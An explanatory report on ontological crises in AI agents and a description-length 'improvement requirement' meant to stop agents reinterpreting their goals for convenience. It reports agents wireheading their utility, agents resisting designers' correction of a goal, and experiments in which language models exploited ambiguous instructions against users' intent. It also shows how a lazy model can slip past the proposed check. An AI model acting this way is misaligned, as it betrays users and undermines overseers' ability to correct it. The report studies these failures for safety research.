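# Using predictive accuracy to keep agents from reinterpreting goals for convenience

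## Goals stated in the terms of a world model

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is any person or thing that acts to achieve a goal. An agent that plans uses a model of its surroundings to predict the result of each action, then picks the action whose predicted result best meets its goal. Often the goal is stated in the model's terms. For example, a goal about the temperature of a room makes sense only in a model that includes rooms and temperatures. A model's *ontology* is the set of states, objects and relations it uses to describe the world.

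An agent that learns will sometimes replace its model with a better one, and the new model may lack some of the old terms. Someone, perhaps the agent itself, then has to restate the goal in the new terms. There is usually more than one way to do this, and some are easier to satisfy than others. One proposed safeguard lets an agent change its ontology only when the new model predicts the agent's observations better than the old one. To judge that safeguard, we first need to understand what goes wrong when a model changes, and a very small world is enough to show it.

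### A corridor of four cells

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells in a row. It can step left or right, and a step against an end wall leaves it where it was. Its only sensor reads left end, right end, or neither. The agent's goal is to stand at the right end.

*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) presents the general form of such a model. A transition rule T(z′ | z, a) gives the probability of each next state z′ when the agent takes action a in state z. An observation rule p(x | z) gives the probability of each reading x when the world is in state z. In the corridor, both rules are deterministic. A step right from cell 2 always leads to cell 3, and cell 3 always produces the reading "neither".

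The goal is expressed as a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each state, with higher numbers for better states. (Levine's version assigns numbers to whole histories of states, readings and actions, which covers goals such as "stay at the right end for as long as possible".) Here the function U gives 1 to cell 4 and 0 to the other three cells. An agent that is unsure what an action will lead to calculates the action's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. It then takes the action with the highest expected utility. A plan with a 70% chance of ending in cell 4 has an expected utility of 0.7.

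Why describe goals this way at all? The classical argument is a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Take a fixed, finite set of outcomes Ω and consider an agent's preferences among lotteries, meaning probability distributions over Ω. Suppose the agent can compare any two lotteries, its preferences never run in a circle, small changes in probability never reverse them abruptly, and mixing two lotteries with the same third one in the same proportion never changes which of the two it prefers. Then there is a function u on Ω such that the agent finds lottery L at least as good as lottery M exactly when

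Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω),

where the sums run over all outcomes ω. The function is unique apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit. But the set Ω is an input to the theorem. An agent that comes to think in terms of different outcomes gets no instruction from it about how to rank them.

### What the agent reads and what it infers

Cells 2 and 3 both produce the reading "neither", so an agent that starts somewhere in the corridor and gets this reading should give each cell a probability of one half if it knows nothing else. If it then steps right, a reading of "right end" means it started in cell 3, and a second "neither" means it started in cell 2 and is now in cell 3.

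The reading is an *observable*, which the agent reads directly, and the cell is a *latent variable*, which the agent has to infer from observables. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formally define the observables at a given decision as the variables the agent can access immediately, and every other variable in the model as latent. Their main example is a system that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, which are observables. Sunshine is latent if no instrument recorded it, but the system can make a reasonable guess about it because sunshine affects the measurements.

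Whether a variable is latent depends on the agent and its instruments. Astronomers inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and the planet was a latent variable for them until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in September 1846.

A goal can concern either kind of variable. Suppose the anemometer behind the weather reports jams and shows "no wind" from then on. The jam makes no difference to a goal about the reading, and anyone can check whether the agent has met that goal without a theory of weather or anemometers. For a goal about the wind itself, the agent needs a model that connects the wind to the instrument, allows for the instrument to break, and infers what it can about the wind from the remaining measurements. Changing the model may change whether the goal counts as met, even if every reading stays the same.

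De Blanc points out that goals about readings avoid the difficulty, since the set of possible sequences of readings stays the same whatever the agent comes to believe. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical idealisation of a learning agent, for example, maximises a reward signal that it receives as one of its inputs. But designers usually want an agent to do something in the outside world. A tutorial on the online forum LessWrong considers an agent whose goal is to see pictures of diamonds. The agent can succeed by arranging for something to seize its webcam and show it pictures. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) gives in its usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

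So there is good reason to state goals in terms of latent variables, but these variables belong to a model that may turn out to be wrong.

### The fifth cell

Suppose the corridor agent starts at the left end and takes three steps to the right. Its model gives probability 1 to the readings "left end", "neither", "neither", "right end". The last reading is instead "neither", to which the model gave probability 0. One more step produces "right end", so the corridor has five cells.

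The agent cannot account for this by revising its belief about which of the four cells it is in. In the theory Levine describes, ordinary learning changes only the agent's belief about the current state, while the world model stays fixed. Levine notes that real agents also revise the model itself, as the corridor agent now must, but sets that complication aside.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
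|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model: reading | left end | neither | neither | right end | no such cell |
| Old model: utility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | no such cell |
| New model: reading | left end | neither | neither | neither | right end |
| New model: utility | undefined | undefined | undefined | undefined | undefined |

De Blanc writes O₀ for the old ontology and O₁ for the new one. The utility function is a map U: O₀ → ℝ, which takes a state of the old ontology and returns a number. The agent now believes that O₁ is the more accurate model, and it predicts states of O₁, which U does not accept as inputs. The agent is in an *ontological crisis*, meaning that its goal is undefined in the world model it now believes. It predicts the corridor better than before but has no way to rank plans.

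The goal has to be restated by the role that cell 4 played in the old model, not by its number. Matching numbers would fill four of the five blanks in the table, but the numbers are only labels, and de Blanc requires any sound method of restating a goal to give the same result however the cells are labeled. In the old model, "the cell at the right end" and "the cell three steps from the left end" both described cell 4, so nobody had to ask which of them the goal meant. In the new model they describe cells 5 and 4 respectively. De Blanc finds it most plausible that the agent should go to the right end. He considers it less natural but acceptable for the agent to go to the cell one step short of it, on the ground that the corridor is longer than expected, and he regards any other answer as counterintuitive.

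That ranking seems right, but it relies on more than U. A reader who has been told in English that the goal is "to stand at the right end" already knows which description matters. The agent has only the numbers 0, 0, 0 and 1, attached to four states that it no longer believes exist.

De Blanc expects that a practical system would hold a probability distribution over many ontologies, with the programmer's utility function carried over to all of them before the agent is switched on. The agent would then not have to reinterpret its goal when it moved from one of these ontologies to another. This approach still requires a rule for carrying the goal over, and it covers only the ontologies that the designer thought to include. De Blanc proposes such a rule, based on a map from new states to old ones.

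### The diamond maximiser

The problem looks less like a technicality when the goal concerns physical matter than it does in the corridor, where the sensible answer is easy to see. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer*, a page from a reference site on AI alignment, poses the problem of specifying a program that would create as much diamond as possible if it ran on an impossibly large computer. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. This goal is deliberately simple and avoids the difficulty of saying what humans value, so any remaining difficulty must have another source.

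In the LessWrong tutorial's example, programmers know atomic physics but have never heard of nuclear physics. Their agent's model represents each carbon atom as a basic token of type 6, with a list of the atoms it is bound to. The utility function counts the type-6 tokens whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 tokens. The goal is precise within that ontology, but the agent then runs experiments that make sense only in terms of nuclei. The natural model of the results contains protons, neutrons and electrons, but no type-6 tokens.

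If the utility function returns 0 for any universe in which it finds no type-6 tokens, the agent becomes indifferent between almost all the futures it considers likely. It then acts for the sake of the tiny remaining probability that carbon atoms are basic after all. If the programmers instead allow only models made of basic atoms, the simplest permitted explanation of the experiments is probably an enormous computer, built of basic atoms, that simulates nuclear physics and sends the output to the agent's webcam. The agent would try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe that houses this computer. Either way, the agent doesn't care about the diamonds its programmers had in mind. The tutorial argues that both designs lead to the same behaviour, and that this behaviour is hard to predict.

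Common sense suggests that the agent should decide that a carbon atom was a nucleus with six protons all along, and carry on. The tutorial calls getting an agent to do this the utility rebinding problem, and LessWrong's *ontology identification* lists a general formula for it as an open question. The common-sense answer is also incomplete. Carbon-12 has six neutrons and carbon-14 has eight, so carbon-14 is heavier, but the two form the same chemical bonds. A diamond of carbon-14 counts in full if "carbon" now means any nucleus with six protons, but is worth nothing if the nucleus must also have six neutrons. The old goal doesn't determine which meaning is correct, because the old model had one token for both isotopes. Arbital's definition removes the ambiguity by allowing any number of neutrons, but only people who already knew about neutrons could have written that clause.

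Such crises may be less common than this suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the problems facing agents who are part of the world they reason about, observes that everything people value seems to exist only in high-level models, such as those containing tables and chairs. Values at that level can survive a revolution in physics. Someone who likes diamonds because they are hard and sparkle need not revise that preference after learning about quarks. This protection fails when the high-level model itself changes, a case that *Embedded Agency* leaves open. People do go through such changes. The LessWrong wiki gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and whose aims, which came from that view of life, stop making sense.

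For artificial agents, the cause may also be much more ordinary than new physics. According to the tutorial, we should expect trouble as soon as an agent finds a more efficient way to represent things it already knows about, because a utility function that looks for type-6 tokens fails just as completely when the agent has only changed how it represents the same things. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) call the general task ontology identification. Given a goal in one ontology and a world model, the task is to find what the goal's terms correspond to in the model.

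The task would be hard even if the agent had no stake in the answer, and the agent has many restatements to choose from. In the corridor, if utilities stay at 0 and 1, each of the five cells can either count as the goal or not, which makes 2⁵ = 32 possible restatements. In one of them, only the right end counts. In another, all five cells count, so the agent has achieved its goal wherever it is and never needs to move. The agent may also have some freedom over the model, since, as *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) emphasises, two models can agree about every observable and still use different latent variables. When the model changes, the agent could therefore choose the restatement that suits it unless something prevents it.

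## What counts as reinterpreting a goal for convenience

An agent that replaces its model chooses both a new model and a *translation* φ, which maps each state of the new model to a state of the old one. A new state s then has utility U(φ(s)), the utility the old goal gave to the corresponding old state. In the five-cell corridor, a translation makes the right end the goal if it maps cell 5 to old cell 4 and every other cell to one of old cells 1 to 3.

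A new model together with a translation is a restatement of the goal. For each restatement r, let v(r) be the expected utility of the best plan the agent would have if it adopted r. The goal is easy to satisfy under r when v(r) is high. A *convenient reinterpretation* is a choice that depends on v in the following way: with the evidence about the world and about the goal's meaning held fixed, raising v(r) makes the agent more likely to adopt r. (An agent might also choose which evidence to gather with an eye to v, a related problem known as riggable learning.)

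This definition doesn't require intention. The agent may plan its choice, or its learning process may strengthen whichever concepts come with high predicted utility. The restatement can also be correct, since an agent can arrive at the right reading because it was the easy one. The direction of the dependence matters, because an overscrupulous agent that always picked the harder reading would also be letting v affect its choice, but not for convenience.

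### Moving the agent to the other end

One possible test based on this definition is to keep the evidence fixed, make the restatement the agent chose the inconvenient one, and see whether the agent still chooses it.

Suppose the corridor agent has walked the whole corridor and now believes the five-cell model. Someone then places it at one of the two ends. Reaching the goal cell is worth 1 and each step subtracts 0.1, so a goal four steps away is worth 0.6. Suppose also that the agent must pick exactly one cell as the goal, which rules out the reading in which every cell counts.

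Three agents in this position could each choose a new cell in a different way. The first makes an honest restatement. It notes that the sensor reading set old cell 4 apart from the other cells, looks for the new cell with the same reading, and picks cell 5. The second makes an honest mistake by matching cells on how many neighbours they have. Old cell 4 had one neighbour, as new cells 1 and 5 do, and the agent breaks the tie by picking the lower number, cell 1. The third calculates v for all five readings and picks the one with the highest v.

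| | Set down in cell 1 | Set down in cell 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest restatement | picks cell 5, worth 0.6 | picks cell 5, worth 1.0 |
| Honest mistake | picks cell 1, worth 1.0 | picks cell 1, worth 0.6 |
| Convenient reinterpretation | picks cell 1, worth 1.0 | picks cell 5, worth 1.0 |

It takes the pair of trials to tell these agents apart. In cell 1, the convenient agent behaves like the mistaken one, so an easy restatement doesn't prove convenience. A correct restatement doesn't rule it out either, because in cell 5 the convenient agent gives the same correct answer as the honest one.

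However, the ease of satisfying an interpretation can be legitimate evidence for it, because designers rarely ask for things they believe to be impossible. If the diamond maximiser learns that its type-6 tokens don't exist, it has some reason to conclude that its programmers meant something that does exist. A fair test therefore has to change the agent's stake without changing what the agent knows about its designers' intentions. The corridor test does this, because the designers wrote the goal before anyone moved the agent. Such a change will often be harder to find in real cases.

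The test is also easier to run on a program, which can be restarted from a saved copy, than on a person. Psychologists instead vary which option is tempting and look for a change in the reasons people give. Mind Hacks' *I only read it for the articles* (2009) describes such an experiment by Chance and Norton. Men rated two magazines, one with more articles and one with more sports coverage, and either magazine could be the swimsuit issue. The men chose the swimsuit issue in both cases, and said they cared more about whichever feature it had more of. According to Mind Hacks, participants in studies like this are usually unaware that they are making up their reasons afterwards.

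### Drift, hacking and goals learned wrongly

An agent's goals can change, or seem to change, in several other ways. *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (Herd, Read and colleagues, 2018) sorts these changes into four types.

- **Motivation drift** is a change in what the agent wants, as when someone learns to like mushrooms.
- **Representation drift** is a change in how the agent interprets the world as it learns, which changes how its goals apply. Someone who values pets might decide that cows are pets too.
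- **Motivation hacking** is a deliberate edit to the system that assigns value, so that the agent finds its goals easier to attain.
- **Representation hacking** is a deliberate change to the agent's world model that makes it predict more value. An agent that values bunnies might decide to simulate them, which is less trouble than keeping real ones.

Convenient reinterpretation is closest to representation hacking, but it doesn't have to be deliberate. It also includes cases where the agent adopts a good new model and goes wrong only by translating its goal into that model in a convenient way. Herd and colleagues' other example of representation hacking is a virtual environment, often called a delusion box, that feeds the agent false signs of success. A delusion box changes what the agent observes, whereas a convenient translation can leave every observation unchanged.

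Representation drift includes both the honest restatement and the honest mistake in the corridor. The pet owner who starts counting cows as pets has more animals to protect, so convenience is an unlikely explanation. Convenience would be a more likely explanation if the owner decided, on the day an old dog needed an expensive operation, that the dog was not really a pet.

Herd and colleagues argue that permanently fixing a goal, the obvious protection against motivation drift, makes representation drift worse, because the goal still has to be applied through concepts that change. They suggest that people cope better because value spreads by association. A Christian who loses their faith may go on helping the poor and find a new justification for it, because they have come to value it in its own right. The drawback is that value can also spread from real bunnies to simulated ones.

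*Goal misgeneralisation* is different from all of these. It occurs when a trained system competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations because that goal coincided with the intended one throughout training. Suppose designers reward an agent for reaching the right end of a corridor, but train it only in four-cell corridors. The agent may learn to stop three steps from the left end, and it will then stop in cell 4 of a five-cell corridor. The goal it learned applies to both corridors, so the agent doesn't need to restate it. It would stop in cell 4 even if stopping there were less convenient, so it passes the counterfactual test despite doing the wrong thing.

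### Judging the future by the current goal

An agent that cares about its goal might refuse to restate it for convenience, even without a safeguard, because its future self would then pursue something else, which the present agent has no reason to want. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out when this reasoning holds.

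In their model of goal changes, the agent picks an ordinary action at each step t and also picks the utility function uₜ₊₁ that it will have at the next step. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies utility by a discount factor γ, which is less than 1, for each step of delay. Let hₖ be the history of actions and sensory inputs up to step k. A *hedonistic* agent chooses what to do by maximising the expected value of

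Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₖ₊₁(hₖ),

where the sum runs over all steps k from t onwards. It scores each future moment with the utility function that it will have by then. Its best move is to install a function that returns 1 whatever happens, which gives it 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the largest total possible. With γ = 0.9 that total is 10.

A *realistic* agent maximises the expected value of

Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₜ(hₖ).

A *realistic* agent scores every future moment with its current utility function and predicts that its later actions will follow from whatever modifications it makes. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. They also describe an *ignorant* agent, which uses its current utility function but doesn't foresee that a modification will change its later behaviour.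 It is therefore indifferent to modifying itself and may damage itself by accident.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface with a bug. The agent can permanently set its own utility to 1 by typing a certain command. The hedonistic agent types it. The realistic agent predicts that its future self would then stop trying to win, which is bad by its current standard, so it keeps playing chess. They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences and judges the future by its current utility function. The proof assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do. One drawback of a realistic agent is that it will resist its designers if they try to correct a badly specified goal.

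This result doesn't rule out convenient reinterpretation by an agent in an ontological crisis. Everitt and colleagues define utility on histories of actions and sensory inputs, so their uₜ, like any goal about readings, never becomes undefined. The corridor agent, however, can't judge anything by U until it has picked a translation φ. It could pick the φ that maps all five new cells to old cell 4. It would then judge every future by an unchanged U, in line with the theorem, but would never need to move.

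The theorem's result can even make a bad choice of goal harder to correct, because an agent that has settled on cell 1 and is realistic in this sense has a reason to resist any later correction to cell 5. Herd and colleagues reach a similar view less formally. They conclude that fixing the goal and judging actions by their predicted results may prevent motivation hacking but doesn't address representation hacking.

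Could the agent judge the translation itself by the old goal, before it gives up the old model? This works better than one might expect. The original corridor model gave probability 0 to the reading that refuted it, so it yields no predictions about what follows. But suppose it had allowed a 1% chance that the sensor fails to notice the right-hand wall. The agent, standing at the left end, can then use the old model to compare three plans, leaving step costs aside:

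- If it stays put, it ends in old cell 1, with utility 0.
- If it walks right until the sensor reads "right end", it ends in old cell 4, with utility 1.
- If it takes exactly three steps right, it also ends in old cell 4, with utility 1.

The old goal thus rules out the lazy translation. But it gives the same score to the other two plans, which lead to different cells in the real corridor, so the agent still has to choose between them. If each step carries a penalty, the agent has a motive to prefer the reading that stops at cell 4. An agent can still choose a reading for convenience wherever the old model and the old goal leave more than one answer open.

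### How far people stretch the evidence

Something similar limits self-serving reasoning in people. In her 1990 review, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Ziva Kunda distinguished reasoning that aims at accuracy from reasoning that aims at a particular conclusion the person wants. She argued that people who want a conclusion still try to be rational, and reach it only if they can put together a justification that would persuade a neutral observer. *Moral judgment as information processing* (2015), a later review, notes that the great majority of domains in which researchers have shown motivated reasoning involve people's judgements about themselves, such as how clever or healthy they are.

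People making a judgement sometimes want to consider a factor that they know they shouldn't. In *Elastic Justification*, Hsee (1996) proposed that this factor has more influence when the factor they think they should consider is "elastic", meaning ambiguous, and found this effect in two studies set in different contexts. In *Stretching the Truth*, Schweitzer and Hsee (2002) studied how people report uncertain private information. In four experiments, the vagueness of the information limited the values that people reported, even when the costs and benefits of misreporting stayed the same.

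*Motivated Interpretations of Deceptive Information* describes a die-rolling experiment that shows more clearly where people stop. Participants earned more for reporting a higher roll. Those who rolled three times but had to report only the first roll lied more than those who rolled once. The pattern of their reports suggested that they were giving the highest of their three rolls.

The averages show how much restraint this involves. An honest reporter averages 3.5. Someone who always reports the highest of three rolls averages about 4.96 and reports a six about 42% of the time. Someone who cares only about the money reports a six every time. People seem to have been willing to report the highest number they actually rolled, even if it came from an extra roll that had no bearing on the question, but not to invent a higher one.

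*Seeing Through the Fog* concludes more broadly from research on ambiguity and dishonesty that how easily people can distort the facts matters more than how much they stand to gain. If the same held for artificial agents, removing ambiguity would do more good than removing temptation. But the usual explanation for this pattern in people is that they want to keep thinking of themselves as honest. A program that maximises v(r) has no such wish, so it will report the six unless its designers build in a limit.

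### Language models with something to gain

Language models learn from human writing, so they might have picked up human habits of motivated reasoning. Pate, He and colleagues (2026) looked for these habits in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, rerunning on ten models four political studies that originally had 8,558 participants in total. In one of the original studies, people read about a 2007 energy law and rated their support for it. Those who expected to have to justify their party affiliation later moved towards their party's position, while those who expected to have to justify their opinion of the law didn't change their views.

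Pate and colleagues gave the models the same material, and the models did not reproduce the human pattern. The researchers compared the models' average answers in each condition with the human averages using Kendall's tau, a correlation that equals 1 when two rankings agree perfectly. Many models declined to answer so often that only 22 of the 40 possible comparisons were usable. Three of the 22 showed a statistically significant positive correlation, and the highest was 0.53.

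That is weaker evidence against convenient reasoning than it may seem. A reminder about party loyalty affects people who have a party, but the models had not been assigned one and had nothing to gain from either answer. Pate and colleagues deliberately did not assign the models personalities, and they cite earlier work in which doing so produced biases resembling motivated reasoning.

Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, gave models an explicit goal that conflicted with a user's request. In one experiment, a model was told to keep as many objects as possible but also to comply with the user, who asked for "some" of them. Llama-3.1-70B handed over a single object in 318 of 480 trials, and it did so whether it had ten objects or ten thousand. When asked separately, it always answered correctly that the user wanted more than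 one. Models distilled from DeepSeek R1, which write out long chains of reasoning, generally gave more than one.

A second experiment comes close to the counterfactual test. The model acts as a tax agent and applies a rule of the form "A and B or C", which can be read as "(A and B) or C" or as "A and (B or C)". A client who meets only condition C is covered by the rule under the first reading but not the second. If the rule imposes a 30% rate on those it covers and 10% on everyone else, the second reading is cheaper for this client. Choi and colleagues paired each such case with one in which the two rates were swapped, so the first reading became cheaper. Across these pairs, the client's average rate is 20% if the model always reads the rule the same way, and lower if it reads the rule for convenience.

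Qwen-2.5-72B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were among the models that exploited this ambiguity more. The stronger models also tended to follow the rules when the wording was unambiguous, much as people stay within what they can justify. In their written reasoning, models that exploited loopholes openly discussed the ambiguity and the conflict between the goals.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the rates may be quite different in current ones. The experiments also differ from an ontological crisis in an important way. Choi and colleagues gave the models a goal that stayed clear throughout, and the models bent someone else's words to serve it. The corridor agent has to interpret its own goal, and it has no second, clearer goal to use in judging which interpretation would benefit it.

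## The improvement requirement and the argument for it

An agent in an ontological crisis needs some standard other than its goal for choosing a new world model. Predictive accuracy is a natural one, since a sensor's readings do not depend on which restatement of its goal the agent would prefer. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of proposals for agents that limit their side effects, describes a problem that such a standard has to prevent. Such an agent measures its impact through its own world model, so it has an incentive to change the model until it "believes" that its impact is low, whether or not that is true.

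The *improvement requirement* lets an agent replace its current model (the *incumbent*) with a proposed one (the *candidate*) only if the candidate predicts the same observations better by a set margin. Stating the rule exactly requires a way to score predictions and a way to penalize complexity.

### Scores that reward honest forecasts

Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability p, and let y be 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. A scoring rule turns the forecast and the outcome into a number. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, treat that number as a penalty, so lower is better. The *Brier score* is the squared error (p − y)². *Log loss*, measured in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of 0.7 for rain has a log loss of 0.51 bits if it rains and 1.74 bits if it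 stays dry.

A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they really hold. Formally, write S(P, Q) for the expected penalty of reporting the distribution P when outcomes follow the distribution Q. The rule is proper if

S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q)

for every P and Q, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. The Brier score and log loss are both strictly proper. Absolute error, |p − y|, looks just as reasonable but isn't proper at all. The table gives the expected penalty of four different reports when the true chance of rain is 0.7.

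| Reported chance of rain | Log loss (bits) | Brier score | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1.07 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The expected log loss for an honest report is 0.7 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.74 = 0.88 bits. Exaggerating to 0.9 reduces the loss if it rains but increases it much more if the day is dry, so the expected loss rises to 0.7 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 3.32 = 1.10 bits. Under absolute error, the same forecaster does best by claiming to be certain of rain. Glenn Brier proposed his score in 1950 to prevent such exaggeration. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, he was the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play".

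The table also shows that proper scores can disagree. Log loss ranks the report of 0.45 above the report of 0.9, while the Brier score ranks them the other way round. Waghmare and Ziegel note that such disagreements between imperfect forecasters can persist even with infinite data. When an agent considers changing its ontology, its current ontology and the candidate will usually both be imperfect, so the choice of score can determine which one ranks higher.

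The gap between 1.10 and 0.88 bits is the price of predicting with the wrong distribution. The *KL divergence* measures this price in general. If outcomes follow Q and a model predicts P, the expected extra log loss is

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(y) log₂(Q(y)/P(y)),

where the sum runs over all outcomes y. It is 0 when P = Q and positive otherwise. It isn't symmetric: predicting 0.9 when the truth is 0.7 costs 0.22 extra bits, and predicting 0.7 when the truth is 0.9 costs 0.17.

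### Why log loss is also a length

The case for log loss over the Brier score comes from data compression. Suppose someone wants to send the corridor agent's readings as a string of 0s and 1s, and expects "neither" half the time and each end a quarter of the time. A good code writes "neither" as 0, "left end" as 10 and "right end" as 11. The lengths of these code words, 1, 2 and 2, equal the log losses of probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

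This is an instance of the Kraft inequality. Making one outcome's code word shorter eventually forces others to be longer, just as raising one probability forces others down. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) uses the inequality to match codes with probability distributions. For any distribution p, there is a code that uses −log₂ p(x) bits for each outcome x, apart from rounding to whole bits, and for any code there is a matching distribution.

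The match also holds for whole sequences. The probability of a sequence is the probability of the first reading, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so the total log loss of a model that predicts one reading at a time equals the number of bits needed to encode the record using that model. A model that predicts better therefore compresses the record better, and the number of bits it saves equals the reduction in log loss.

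Fit to past data is not enough by itself. A "model" that simply lists every reading the agent has ever received gives the record probability 1 and has a log loss of 0. It has learned nothing, and it beats every honest model on the data it lists. Jorma Rissanen's *two-part code*, published in 1978, deals with this by charging for the model too. The sender first transmits the model and then transmits the data encoded with its help. The *description length* is the total,

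L(M) + L(D | M),

where L(M) is the number of bits needed to state the model M, and L(D | M) is its log loss on the data D. The model that lists the readings pays nothing in the second part, but it has to spell out the whole list in the first.

Adjustable parameters also lengthen the description, but by less. According to Grünwald and Roos, fitting d parameters to n observations adds roughly (d/2) log₂ n bits, plus a constant, for many standard models. With a thousand observations, that is about 5 bits per parameter. Adding a parameter to an agent's world model therefore shortens the description only if better predictions save more bits than the parameter adds.

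### The rule

Let M₀ be the incumbent, M₁ the candidate, and D the record of shared observables. The agent may adopt M₁ only if

L(M₁) + L(D | M₁) ≤ L(M₀) + L(D | M₀) − k.

The designers choose the margin k, a positive number of bits. A larger margin gives more protection against data that favor a model by chance, but it slows learning. L(M) depends on the language the models are written in. The models predict readings given the agent's actions, so failing to predict what the agent decides to do doesn't count against either model.

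Both models must be scored on the same data. Weather is easier to forecast in some places and seasons than in others, and *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) notes that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same situations. An agent that could test the incumbent on hard days and the candidate on easy ones could get almost any change approved. The improvement must also be measured as a difference in bits, not as a percentage. A percentage improvement over a reference forecast is one kind of skill score, and Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper.

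No published paper appears to state this rule in full, so this report assembles it from existing parts. An early informal source, the blog post *What's a good ontology?* (2015), proposes judging ontologies by accuracy and simplicity, as machine learning does when it adds a complexity penalty to a measure of error. It also observes that changing one's ontology generally means changing one's values, since someone who doesn't believe that civil rights exist, for example, can't prioritize them.

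The condition most similar to the improvement requirement comes from *Axionic Agency*, a series of papers by David McFadzean that lists the language model ChatGPT 5.2 as co-author. In *The Interpretation Operator*, McFadzean (2025) forbids an agent to adopt a new interpretation of its goal if doing so lowers its predictive score. The score can use any proper scoring rule that ignores how well the agent satisfies the goal. The stated purpose is to block "reinterpretation for convenience". McFadzean's condition is weaker than the improvement requirement because it lets an agent switch between two models that predict equally well, subject to his other constraints. The improvement requirement allows that switch only if the new model is at least k bits shorter to state.

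Some working systems also use predictive tests for model changes, though not to protect goals. *Memento 3* (2026) uses one to improve prediction and decision-making. Its agent, built on a language model, keeps a written rulebook about its environment and a program that carries out the rulebook. The agent adopts a revised pair for planning only if the program follows the rulebook and reproduces every recorded observation when the agent replays its recorded actions. The test compares the revised pair with the data but not with the current pair. It also makes no allowance for noise, so a single faulty reading would count against a correct model.

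### Scoring the corridor

The improvement requirement is very easy to meet with the perfect sensor described earlier. The four-cell model assigned probability 0 to the reading that refuted it, so its log loss is infinite, and any candidate that assigned that reading some probability does better. A noisy sensor makes a better test. Suppose each reading is correct with probability 0.9 and each of the two wrong readings has probability 0.05.

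A *crossing* is four presses from a known end towards the other end. An agent that doesn't know where it is can reach the left end under either model by pressing left four times. The two models predict different readings at only one point during a crossing.

| After press | Four-cell model expects | Five-cell model expects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | neither | neither |
| 2 | neither | neither |
| 3 | right end | neither |
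| 4 | right end | right end |

If the corridor really has five cells, there are three possibilities for the reading after the third press:

- With probability 0.9 it is "neither". The five-cell model gave this 0.9 and the four-cell model gave it 0.05, so the five-cell model gains log₂(0.9/0.05) = log₂(18) = 4.17 bits.
- With probability 0.05 the sensor wrongly shows "right end", and the five-cell model loses 4.17 bits.
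- With probability 0.05 the sensor wrongly shows "left end". Both models gave this 0.05, so neither gains.

The expected gain per crossing is 0.85 × log₂(18) = 3.54 bits. This is also the KL divergence between the true distribution of that reading and the one the four-cell model predicts. At the far end the agent can turn round and cross back, and the models' predictions differ again at the third press.

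Suppose the five-cell model takes 10 more bits to state. On average, it makes up this difference after about three crossings, which gain it 10.6 bits. With a margin of k bits, the average wait is about (10 + k)/3.54 crossings, or six if k is 10. Three crossings cover the 10 bits only if the sensor is right at all three deciding readings, which happens 73% of the time. If the corridor has four cells, the five-cell model starts 10 bits behind and on average falls a further 3.54 bits behind with each crossing.

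So the rule chooses correctly between these two models. But the agent might propose a more convenient model, in which the corridor has a single cell, pressing a button does nothing, and each reading is "neither", "left end" or "right end" with probabilities 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15. The agent translates the one cell as old cell 4, so it is always at its goal and never has to move. If the real corridor has five cells, the expected log losses are as follows.

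| Model | Expected log loss per crossing (bits) |
|---|---|
| Four cells (incumbent) | 5.82 |
| One cell | 4.84 |
| Five cells | 2.28 |

The lazy one-cell model beats the incumbent four-cell model. Its predictions are vague for every reading, but the four-cell model makes one confident error per crossing, which log loss penalizes heavily. The one-cell model's loss is almost a bit lower per crossing, so it clears a margin of k bits after roughly k crossings, and sooner if it is shorter to state. Once it is the incumbent, the five-cell model could beat it in turn, but somebody has to propose that model, and an agent that believes it has already reached its goal has no reason to.

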